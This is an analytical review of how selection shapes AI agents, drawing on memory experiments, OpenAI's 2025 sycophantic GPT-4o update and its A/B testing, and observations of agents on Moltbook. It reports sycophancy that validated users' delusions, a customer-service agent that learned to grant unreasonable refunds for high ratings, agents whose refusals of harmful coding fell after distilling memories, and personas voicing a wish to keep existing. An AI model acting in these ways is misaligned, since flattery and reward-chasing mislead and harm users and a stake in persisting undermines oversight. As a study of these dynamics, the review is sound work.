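Systems that stored the raw conversation lost none of the facts. A memory that the model repeatedly summarised had lost 88 per cent of them by session 50 with GPT-4o-mini and 56 per cent with the newer GPT-6 Luna. When the agent managed its own notes, it lost 76 per cent with the older model and 9 per cent with the newer one. The newer model did worse with a third design, which consolidates old and new material, losing 97 per cent compared with 88 per cent for the older model.

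As in a transmission chain, selection can occur among the facts inside summaries, but not among whole summaries. With GPT-4o-mini, the consolidating memory kept up with facts that changed but lost many that never did, presumably because each update brought the changing facts up again. If so, a fact's chance of surviving depended on how often it came up, though nobody had decided that changing facts were more valuable.

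Maintenance can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that writes the memory at session 30 and compared this with a run without a replacement. In the worst case, the consolidating system lost 64 percentage points more of the stored facts when Claude Haiku 4.5 was replaced than when it was kept. Stores of raw text hardly changed. The losses depended on how the new model rewrites notes, and a stronger model could lose more than a weaker one. A developer who upgrades the model behind thousands of agents could therefore change all their memories in the same direction without any user choosing between agents.

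Keeping everything creates other problems. A simple system that searched the raw conversation gave an outdated value for more than half of the facts that had changed. As similar material accumulated, its accuracy on facts still in the store also fell by 37 points, because the search often returned the wrong passage. Records can compete for a place in the prompt even if the software never deletes them. Better handling of old information can help. *PAST-Bench*, a benchmark of how personal agents benefit from experience, reports that the Hermes+ system improved most on tasks where the agent had to replace outdated information.

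### Unsafe habits from successful work

An agent can pick up a dangerous habit from memories of successful work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software problems and distil strategies from them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 per cent before this process to 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its prompt.

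Nobody chose the strategies in order to make the agent obedient, but the strategies may have encouraged it to solve every problem it received, including harmful ones. The experiment compared an agent with memory to one without, so it doesn't show whether the choice of strategies mattered or any coding advice would have had the same effect.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote histories of past successes and failures for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models. No model acted unsafely without the histories. When given them, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each responded in more than 60 per cent of cases with actions that had succeeded before but now harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the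 experiment shows how such memories can affect an agent, but not how often agents acquire them.

In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built its own history over 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety on test requests collapsed.

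Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide independently helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. In the cases with written histories, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

### Three retention rules

The experiments involve three ways of deciding which records stay, and only one of them contains a correctness check.

| Retention rule | Example | Rejects wrong records? |
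|---|---|---|
| Keep what succeeded on a check | Adding only work that matches the correct answer | Yes, as far as the check can detect them |
| Keep what the user approved | Saving a refund as a success after a high rating | Only if users notice the error and object |
| Keep what is recent or often retrieved | Deleting records that the agent rarely uses | No |

Suppose an agent produces 100 records, half of them wrong. A check that passes 90 per cent of the correct records and 20 per cent of the wrong ones would keep 45 correct records and 10 wrong ones, so 18 per cent of the store would be wrong. Now suppose the agent instead keeps the records that users approve, and they approve 50 per cent of the correct ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones because the wrong ones are more flattering. It would keep 25 correct records and 40 wrong ones, raising the share of errors from 50 to 62 per cent.

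Under a rule based on recency or retrieval, errors in a record affect whether it is kept only if they change how often it comes up. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, deleting rarely retrieved records never changed performance by more than about 1.5 points. *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Khushiyant, 2025) gives a simple example with simulated foragers that don't use language models. Their memory of a food source weakens by 1.5 per cent per step, and the software deletes it when its strength falls below 0.2. A memory that starts at full strength and gets no reinforcement can therefore last about 107 steps, whether or not the food is still there. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* feature also uses this kind of rule.

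Correctness checks vary in quality. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a system that tests each candidate memory on the decision it came from before keeping it. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this raised success by 28.6 per cent compared with admitting memories by the size of their effect alone. *Darwinian Memory* (2026), which presents a memory store for agents that operate apps, models how many bad records remain in the long run. That number depends on how often the agent fails and on the ratio of errors the verifier misses to errors it catches. The ratio is 0.25 for a verifier that catches 80 per cent of errors and about 0.05 for one that catches 95 per cent.

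A check also catches only the problems it tests for, so a memory could pass every test of whether code works and still make an agent more willing to write malware.

### Learning or selection

One objection is that an agent which improves its notes is simply learning. *MLC-Agent* (2025) distinguishes evolutionary learning, which is driven by mutation and selection, from memory, which lets an individual draw on past experience. Usage varies, though, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) discusses systems that learn from stored experience under the heading "Memory Evolution".

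*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the opposite view for memory that several agents share. Agents propose different versions of a memory, a governance process filters them, and the chosen versions become lasting shared records while others stay private or are discarded. Shared memory fits Lewontin's conditions better than one agent's private notes do, because a shared record can spread to other agents and shape what they write.

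Learning and selection can also follow the same arithmetic. Suppose half of an agent's records on refunds show it granting them at once, and half show it checking the policy first. The agent imitates both kinds equally often, users approve 90 per cent of the immediate refunds and 60 per cent of the checks, and only approved responses enter the next store. Immediate refunds will then make up 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent, of the new store. Now suppose a statistician thinks it equally likely that customers approve 90 per cent of replies or 60 per cent. After one approval, Bayes' rule gives the 90 per cent hypothesis a probability of 60 per cent. Both calculations multiply each starting share or probability by its approval rate, then divide by the total.

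This similarity means that a process can be both learning and selection, but it doesn't show that every change in memory is selection. Selection among records changes their proportions, which usually takes many records, whereas a model can generalise from a single example. The sudden change in the customer-service agent looks more like generalisation, although one record could also have a large effect if the software retrieved it for most of the test requests.

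Whether there is selection also depends on whether one counts notes or agents. Suppose 100 agents each have a store in which half the notes are flattering. The flattering notes spread at the same rate as the flattering configurations in the earlier example, so their share rises by 4.5 percentage points in one round. In a Price equation for notes, selection accounts for the whole rise. In a Price equation for agents, selection is zero because every agent continues and none is copied, so the same rise appears in the transmission term. A company that recorded only which agents its users kept would therefore find no selection, even as every agent became more flattering. Price extended his equation to nested levels of this kind in 1972.

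## Product records of how users and developers choose between agents

Product records are needed to learn which retention rules companies and users apply, because experiments can only show what a given rule would do. The fullest public record concerns OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and one of its models, GPT-4o. ChatGPT users don't own separate agents as OpenClaw users do, but the record is still relevant because the model is the largest part of an agent that anyone can keep or replace. A trait that spreads through a model can also reach every agent running on it.

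### The A/B test as a retention rule

Developers often run an A/B test before releasing a new version of a product. They give the new version to a random sample of users, leave the others on the old one, and compare the two groups on measures such as ratings. If the new version does better, they release it to everyone; otherwise, they usually drop it. The test is therefore a retention rule for versions. If the decision depends on a fixed metric, that metric is a fitness function, although it measures how users react rather than whether the answers are right.

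OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists three types of measures used in the company's tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

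A test on return rates favours anything that brings people back. Better answers do this, but so might agreeing with users, ending every reply with a new question, or hiding uncertainty so that users don't try a rival product. A change that developers make for another reason can unintentionally produce one of these behaviours, and it will then do better on the test.

Large tests can detect very small effects. For example, one could show that a slightly more flattering version raises the share of users who return the next day from 60 to 60.5 per cent.

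| Users on each version | Chance that the flattering version has the higher return rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

With only two variants in a population, drift would normally outweigh an advantage this small. It doesn't here because the company makes a single decision for everyone, based on data from many thousands of people.

However, each test yields only a yes or a no. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and five yes-or-no decisions carry only enough information to pick one option out of 32. Training uses far more information. People involved in training GPT-4o said that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their preferences, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima. A/B tests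 had therefore probably done little to shape the behaviour of models by late 2025. They could matter more if companies test many more changes. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for such tests.

The count of five also leaves out smaller decisions. OpenAI often separately tests many minor adjustments to training and then combines them into one model.

### The April 2025 update

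In the spring of 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes. Some involved memory and fresher data. Another added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, so training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers people had rated well. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

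In review, the update generally did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model praised users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

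The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a harsher account from a *New York Times* investigation. The version staff called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers released it anyway. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, favourable user data outweighed the doubts of people who had studied the model.

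The flattery probably came from training, where the ratings acted much like the audience approval in *Moloch's Bargain*. The A/B test then gave OpenAI a reason to keep it. It is unclear whether users preferred the new version because of its flattery, since the same update made other changes they may have liked.

The rollback was in part a designer overruling popularity, because the test results had been good, but it was also a response to newer evidence from users. OpenAI made the decision after two days of watching early use and user feedback, while people on X and Reddit were posting the model's most absurd compliments. A user may enjoy a flattering answer in a short test and tire of the flattery within a week, so a test that ends too early can favour a version that people would not keep using. The result of selection can therefore depend on how long developers wait before measuring users'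 preferences.

### Whether people return to an assistant that agrees with them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of agreement. They first tested 11 models, which on average endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members judge who is at fault in a dispute. The forum had found all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases.

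Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how people react. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

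Participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to the same source with similar questions. Across the three experiments, people who had received agreement felt 62, 43 and 25 per cent more certain that they were right, and were 28, 21 and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends.

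One of the experiments also varied tone, with some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on rated quality or willingness to return. If that holds more widely, users favour agreement more than friendliness, and a developer could keep a warm style without the flattery.

The study comes close to measuring selection pressure but falls short in three ways. Participants rated their intention to return on a seven-point scale, but the study didn't record whether they came back. Flattering configurations scored 13 per cent higher than plain ones, which doesn't imply a 13 per cent higher return rate. If they did leave 1.13 copies each round for every 1.00 left by plain ones, they would grow from half the population to 77 per cent in ten rounds. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so none of them chose between two assistants.

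The third gap is that the experiments compared agreement only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as mild approval. Real users mostly choose between assistants that both agree with them a good deal, so the difference in appeal is presumably smaller. The participants were also all in the United States.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, and that training on users' satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards it. The experiments support the premise that flattery earns better ratings, but they don't show that such ratings made the 11 models agreeable. OpenAI notes that trying to make a model supportive can have unintended side effects, which could also explain the sycophancy without any selection by users.

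### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

The earlier version of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT after the rollback. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI began rolling out its successor, GPT-5. Willison (2025), a software blogger, noted that the older models disappeared from a consumer account as soon as it received GPT-5. Many users protested. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would come back for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August the model was in the menu by default for all paying users, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

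Here some users clearly decided which version persisted, against the developer's original plan. OpenAI (2026) attributes the change of plan to a subset of subscribers who wanted more time to move their creative work to a new model and who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. A protest can succeed because a minority cares a great deal, even if most users are indifferent, whereas an A/B test averages over everyone in the sample, so a few people with strong feelings hardly affect the result.

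Altman's public promise to watch usage made continued use a condition for keeping GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure is a poor measure of popularity because OpenAI had restricted access to the model. According to To Vima, only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one ChatGPT user in 20 had access, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could have chosen it.

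People briefed on the decision said that OpenAI officials also wanted to scrap GPT-4o because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. In the same period, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and a killing that involved ChatGPT users. Altman had said in October that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. By then the company had grounds to remove it regardless of usage, so the retirement is weak evidence that a usage rule decided the matter.

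GPT-4o's style outlasted the model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, feedback from GPT-4o users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies are. People's attachment to one model thus affected how engineers built later ones. A record of only which models survived would omit this influence and show GPT-4o as a variant that died out.

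The retirement also changed configurations that people were still using. ChatGPT users can build custom versions with their own instructions, which OpenAI calls GPTs. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that GPTs running on a retired model move automatically to the closest newer one, though business customers could keep GPT-4o in theirs until 3 April 2026. The switch kept each GPT's instructions but changed the model interpreting them. If many GPTs changed their tone that spring, the cause was a single decision by OpenAI, and comparing which GPTs people kept would not reveal it.

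Meanwhile, GPT-4o remained available through the API, which lets outside developers run a model in their own software. Agents built on it could keep running as before, so a model can be removed from the product where the public argued about it and still be used in agents elsewhere.

### A feature that lost users

A rule based on return visits can favour speed as well as flattery. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. Four months later, OpenAI removed it for people on the free and $5 plans, who now get the fast model unless they choose otherwise. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a *WIRED* report in which a source said the router had reduced daily users because the slow models could take minutes to answer.

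If the source is right, users lost a feature that often gave them better answers because they came back less often after a long wait. This didn't require anyone to prefer worse answers.

Cost could explain the change just as well. Shortly after launch, Altman said that the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models, which are expensive to run, from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. OpenAI kept the router for subscribers on higher plans, among whom the share using these models had risen from 7 to 24 per cent, and that decision would also fit an effort to save money. OpenAI told *WIRED* that feedback showed free users preferred the ordinary chat.

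The router had also been sending messages with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. This function disappeared along with the rest, although nothing in the report suggests that users disliked it. The opposite happens when a persona file spreads because it comes bundled with a useful tool. OpenAI says its newer fast model scores better on safety benchmarks, so the loss may not have made users less safe.

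### Personas that people talk about

A language model can write as many characters besides the helpful assistant. Which one a user meets depends on the prompt, hints about who is asking, and the text the model learned from. Selection can act on these characters even when nobody chooses between products. When a chatbot produces something startling, people post it online and argue about it. Developers later train new models on internet text that includes those posts, and users who have read them expect to meet the same character. Characters that attract more attention should therefore recur more often.

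Some users have reported agents that express a wish to go on existing, ask people to spread the word, and often call themselves Nova. Few people would post about a persona that had the same beliefs about itself but denied them and asked the user to delete the conversation, so later models would rarely learn it from posts. Such a persona could also be common today without anyone knowing.

Some evidence supports part of this argument. Users have gotten Meta's Llama models to adopt Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. One Llama model apparently also adopted the persona of Jabberwacky, a 1990s chatbot, unprompted. Personas can therefore pass from one company's product to another company's model through text alone, which provides the inheritance that selection requires.

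The idea that provocative personas spread because they are provocative is still conjecture. Sydney fits the idea, but people were also deliberately trying to bring it back. Jabberwacky reappeared without ever having caused a comparable stir, which suggests that a persona can recur without one. Developers also work against any such effect when they filter what reaches users or train a model to stay in its assistant role.

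User reports can't show whether selection is happening, because they would be lopsided even without it. Suppose a model produces a talkative persona and a secretive one in 1,000 conversations each. If one user in ten posts about the talkative persona and one in a thousand posts about the secretive one, there will be 100 posts about the first and one about the second. An observer would conclude that the talkative persona was 100 times as common. Selection begins only if those posts make the next model produce the talkative persona more often.

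An experiment could test this by training two copies of a model, one with posts about a persona in its data and one without, and comparing how often each produces the persona unprompted. Repeating it with dull and provocative personas, using the same number of posts for each, would show whether provocation itself makes a model more likely to produce a persona. If it doesn't, provocation could still help a persona spread by getting people to write more posts about it.

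### Downloads and rankings

Skill registries record choices closer to those that shape agent ecosystems, because people use them to copy parts of configurations. ClawHub ranks skills partly by downloads, so a skill that gains an early lead by luck can widen it.

A simple model shows how much luck can affect downloads. Two equally good skills start with one download each, and each new user picks between them in proportion to their downloads so far. In half of all runs, the leading skill has at least three quarters of all downloads in the long run. If one skill is better, so that its downloads count for 10 per cent more when users choose, it is ahead after 10,000 downloads in only about 70 per cent of runs. A registry that behaved like this would select for the better skill, but the worse one would still often have more downloads.

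Real users also read descriptions and take advice from friends, which may weaken the effect of the ranking. A registry could test this by showing the same skills in random order to some visitors and comparing the downloads. The more a skill's downloads depended on its position, the more the counts would reflect the ranking rather than what users thought of the skill.

Download counts are also weak evidence because users download a skill before trying it, so the count measures how attractive the name and description are. If most users remove a popular skill within a day, its download count overstates how far it has spread. The equivalent of ChatGPT's return rate would be the share of installed skills still in use after a month. If the ranking were also randomised, these figures would show how strongly a skill's own traits affect its chance of being kept.

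### How much the developers decide

Boudry could cite most of this history as support for the breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control the copying. Engineers planned each version of GPT-4o, managers approved it, and the company could withdraw it. Users had few versions to choose from, and their preferences couldn't favour one that nobody had built. The arithmetic of A/B tests shows that the small number of versions doesn't make users' choices a matter of luck, but it limits what those choices can achieve. Selection can build complicated traits through gradual improvement across many slightly different variants, and there is little room for that when a company releases five major updates a year.

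Developers can also change the rule for which versions they keep. After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. Like a correctness check, such a test rejects a version before the company compares popularity. If three candidates win the approval of 70, 75 and 80 per cent of users and the most popular one fails the test, the company releases the one with 75 per cent. Users' approval still decides between the versions that pass, so it will keep favouring any kind of flattery that the test doesn't detect.

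Deliberate design sometimes favours the same traits that users reward. According to The Decoder, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because of competition, when GPT-5 wasn't connecting emotionally with enough users. The company wanted 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year, and it brought back a warmer tone in October. The redesign was intentional, but users' behaviour had helped to set its goal. Engineers who aim at the same numbers that an A/B test measures can reach a more agreeable model faster than trial and error would.

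The power to overrule users also depends on controlling the copies. OpenAI could replace the model behind ChatGPT for everyone in about a day because every conversation runs on its servers. Nobody can do that with a persona file that thousands of people have copied onto their own machines. ClawHub can hide a skill from its listings, but owners who have already installed it may keep using it and pass it on.

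## Observations of running agent populations

Researchers can record what AI agents do in public, though they can't look inside the thousands of private machines the agents run on. They have done this most thoroughly on Moltbook, a social network that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities, except that only AI agents may take part and people may only read. Schlicht says his agent wrote the site's code.

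### How agents join Moltbook and act there

Agents on Moltbook usually run on OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, the software now runs continuously and works with models from several companies. OpenClaw runs on the agent owners' machines, so nobody can replace every OpenClaw agent overnight the way OpenAI could replace the model behind ChatGPT.

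Joining Moltbook gives the site some of that power, though. *Form Without Function* describes the process:

1. The agent installs Moltbook's skill, a text file that explains how to use the site.
2. It registers with a single request, and its owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X.
3. The skill tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, OpenClaw's timed list of recurring jobs, which runs every 30 minutes by default.
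4. At each check, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It looks at the feed, may comment on something or write a post, and then stops until the next check.

The agent downloads the checklist afresh each time, so Moltbook's operators can change what thousands of separately owned agents do by editing one file.

Some accounts did not work this way. The busiest agent still active at the end of the study made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. No language model writes a comment that fast, so a script was probably sending text in batches. Another early study found no reliable four-hour rhythm in posts from the first days, when the site scheduled visits about every four hours.

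### What the votes favoured

*Form Without Function* covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments on Moltbook from 40 days between January and March 2026. Moltbook filters content as Reddit does. Agents can vote posts and comments up or down, scores affect what appears high in the feed, and each agent has a reputation score called karma. A low score makes other agents less likely to read a post and borrow from it, so votes can select among posts without deleting any.

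Agents hardly used votes to filter content. They left 97.3 per cent of comments and 53.9 per cent of posts without an upvote, and cast only 1,084 downvotes across all 6.7 million comments. Votes didn't discourage harmful posting either. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content, according to an automated classifier, received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

The votes that agents did cast had little to do with a post's content. Post length accounted for only about 0.4 per cent of the variation in upvotes (a correlation of 0.063). The number of comments correlated more strongly with upvotes (0.317), probably because a post with a few early votes rises in the feed, where more agents see it and respond. As with download rankings for skills, a post can get that early lead by luck.

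Length mattered much more for whether a post got any response. Posts of up to ten words drew a comment or an upvote 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 84.8 per cent for posts of 500 words or more. Spam could explain much of this apparently strong selection for long posts. Most posts in the largest community, m/general, were one-line commands for creating units of a cryptocurrency token, and these commands made up about two-fifths of all posts on the site. If agents ignored them, long posts would seem to have an advantage even if length made no difference among ordinary posts.

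The token commands are also the clearest case of text multiplying on Moltbook. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 356,389 of them on 9 February, or 96 per cent of that day's posts. The accounts' owners presumably hoped the tokens would gain value. A lack of votes didn't stop them, since an unpopular post has almost no downside for its author. The built-in filter therefore seems to have selected very weakly on content, while owners' aims had a large effect on what filled the site.

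Some of the figures in *Form Without Function* are uncertain. The crawler made a second, more thorough pass over only 7,243 busy posts, so it may have missed late votes on other posts. The preprint also gives two different Gini coefficients for karma, 0.935 and 0.966. The coefficient runs from 0, if all agents have the same amount, to 1, if a single agent has everything, so both values indicate extreme inequality.

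A larger inconsistency is in the average word overlap between a comment and the post it answers, which is 0.69 per cent in one passage and 3.2 per cent in another. Both figures are low, but they are weak evidence that agents ignored the posts, because the measure divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts combined. A comment of ten different words, all taken from a post with 100 different words, would score only 10 per cent.

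### Which agents kept going

Votes don't remove agents from Moltbook. An agent may stop posting because its owner switches it off, deletes the skill or no longer wants to pay for the model. *Form Without Function* reports that 92.7 per cent of the 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent, meaning they did nothing in the last two days of the study. The largest group last appeared around 1 and 2 February, during a burst of activity on the site.

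Such a large loss could involve strong selection or none. If every agent had the same 7 per cent chance of stopping each day, whatever its traits, about 93 per cent would have stopped after 36 days. The preprint doesn't report whether any trait predicted which agents lasted, so its dropout figure doesn't show how much selection occurred.

A researcher could test this with similar data, because the 3,918 agents still active are enough to make chance effects small. If half of the 53,809 agents had a flattering tone and tone made no difference to survival, the flattering share among the survivors would typically be within a percentage point of 50 per cent. A share of 55 per cent would be good evidence that survival was related to tone. It wouldn't show that tone was the cause, since owners who write flattering persona files might also be more patient.

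Silence may also have had different causes at different times. Around 1 March, a new version of the checklist included an instruction not to post just because an agent hadn't posted for a while. Some agents that were quiet on 8 and 9 March may have been following that instruction while their owners kept running them as before.

Even if a trait predicted survival, selection would only cull agents unless new agents resembled the survivors. Owners might copy setups that seem to do well, but public data can't show whether owners copy them. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) notes that an agent's persona and instruction files stay on the machine where it runs and are not accessible from Moltbook.

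### Six changes to the instructions

Moltbook's own files are easier to study because the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, kept 41 copies of them. *Form Without Function* uses these copies to identify six changes and compares activity in the seven days before and after each one. For the last change, the period afterward is four days.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
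| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Checks every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
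| 25 February | Maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with an instruction not to post merely because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The preprint concludes that hard constraints changed behaviour at once, whereas agents ignored softer guidance until it became a step in the checklist. For example, Moltbook's skill file had already mentioned upvoting, with little effect. After the March checklist made it an explicit step, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The rise was small, and four days of data are too few to tell whether it lasted.

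The limits on new agents are the preprint's best example of a hard constraint, but they can't fully explain the drop in activity. The limits allowed three posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, so the site apparently didn't hold all of them to the limit. Their average number of comments fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the limit of 20. Perhaps a few very active agents had written most of the earlier comments, or something else reduced commenting that week.

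The ban on cryptocurrency promotion also had less effect than the 83 per cent fall suggests. Cryptocurrency's share of m/general only fell from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, so all other posts there fell by about 79 per cent over the same period. Most of the drop was therefore part of a general decline. The share fell to 15.1 per cent in the week before 25 February but rose to 53.1 per cent in the week after. The site had loosened its rules on following by then, and the new maths puzzle didn't keep the spam out.

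None of these comparisons has a control group, because Moltbook gave the new files to everyone. The March checklist is still a plausible cause of the fall in posting, since it told agents to post less and they did. But "don't post just because it's been a while" is a soft constraint. Including an instruction in the checklist that agents carry out may matter more than how strictly Moltbook words or enforces it.

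The checklist could make agents quieter without anyone removing a noisy agent or copying a quiet one. In the Price equation for agents, that change is therefore part of the transmission term.

### Norms and communities

Feng and colleagues found more order on Moltbook. They followed 148,000 agents for a month and looked for recurring kinds of post in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. Software grouped each community's posts by similarity, and a language model judged whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. At least one group met this test in 130 of the 189 communities.

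This method is likely to find norms, because the ten posts closest to the centre of a group will usually look alike. The researchers tested the judge on the token commands, which a simple program can recognise, and its results matched the program's almost perfectly. However, identical lines of code are much easier to recognise than a shared way of writing about philosophy.

*Form Without Function* looks at topics instead. Of 863 communities with enough posts to analyse, only 12 kept to a narrow range of topics, and 92.5 per cent contained nearly all of the 13 topics in the classification. The travel community had no posts about travel. Both findings can be true, since a community can have one recurring kind of post among many unrelated ones.

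Posts can recur without selection, as the experiments with chains of language models showed. If many agents run on similar models and read the same community description, they may write similar posts without seeing each other's. A researcher could test this by giving some agents only the description and others both the description and earlier posts. If the second group followed the community's pattern more closely, the agents would be learning it from each other.

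Agents also objected to the flood of token commands. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the tokens in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. Some complaints came from communities that the commands hadn't reached. The complaints look like an attempt to enforce a norm, but a complaint affects which posts spread only if someone acts on it. Cryptocurrency posts later returned to m/general, which suggests that the objections had little lasting effect there.

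Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, report a related pattern in 39,026 early posts. They classified 18.4 per cent of the posts as containing instructions, and a higher proportion of the replies to these posts warned against unsafe behaviour. They interpret this as agents regulating each other. However, they classified text by counting keywords, so "use" or "should" could mark a post as an instruction and "risky" could mark a reply as a warning. Developers also train models to caution people about dangerous instructions, and an agent trained this way would give the same warning even if it were the only agent on the site.

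The strongest hint of selection in Feng and colleagues' data is that 71 per cent of the 9,214 agents with a usable persona description wrote posts that matched the description less closely after their most upvoted post than before it. If agents were repeating whatever had earned votes, the votes would be selecting among each agent's habits, even though they had no effect on whether the agent stayed.

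But agents also strayed from their personas over time. In a separate analysis of agents active for at least a week, the average match between agent and persona fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Some of the change after a popular post would therefore probably have happened anyway. A fairer test would compare the change after a popular post with the change after a randomly chosen post by the same agent. It would also check whether later posts resembled the popular one, because a weaker match with the persona doesn't show what the agent is moving towards.

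The evidence that votes make agents post more has a similar weakness. The agents with the most karma wrote about 60 per cent of their posts after their most upvoted one, but this share fell to about 35 per cent among less popular agents. If votes landed on posts at random, about half of an agent's posts would, on average, come after its most upvoted one. Only the most popular agents exceeded that share, and they may have kept posting for other reasons.

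An agent's choice of community seems to depend more on the community than on the agent. Li and colleagues used ten weeks of Moltbook data to predict which new community each agent would enter next. Recommending the most popular communities worked better than a standard method that learns each agent's tastes, and adding persona descriptions didn't help. The best method used data on which communities tend to share members.

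Agents that mostly go where others already are will make big communities bigger, as in a neutral model. The instructions probably contributed too, since every posting example in the archived files used m/general, which ended up with 63.4 per cent of all posts. But the prediction test can't rule out individual tastes, because the agents in it had visited only about two communities each on average, which gives little evidence of their preferences.

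### Memory and inheritance

Published accounts disagree about whether Moltbook's agents remember anything between visits. *Form Without Function* describes them as having no persistent memory across sessions. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* describes a local store of past interactions that gives OpenClaw agents continuity. Li and colleagues say that memory files are optional and typically don't hold an agent's full browsing history. This last account best fits OpenClaw's documentation, so probably only some of the agents had persistent memory.

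An agent with memory can carry lessons from one check to the next. If it ends a comment with a question and gets several replies, it can note that questions draw replies and keep asking them. Without memory, the agent loses that lesson by the next check, unless the agent or its owner has written it into the persona file or the agent comes across the thread again.

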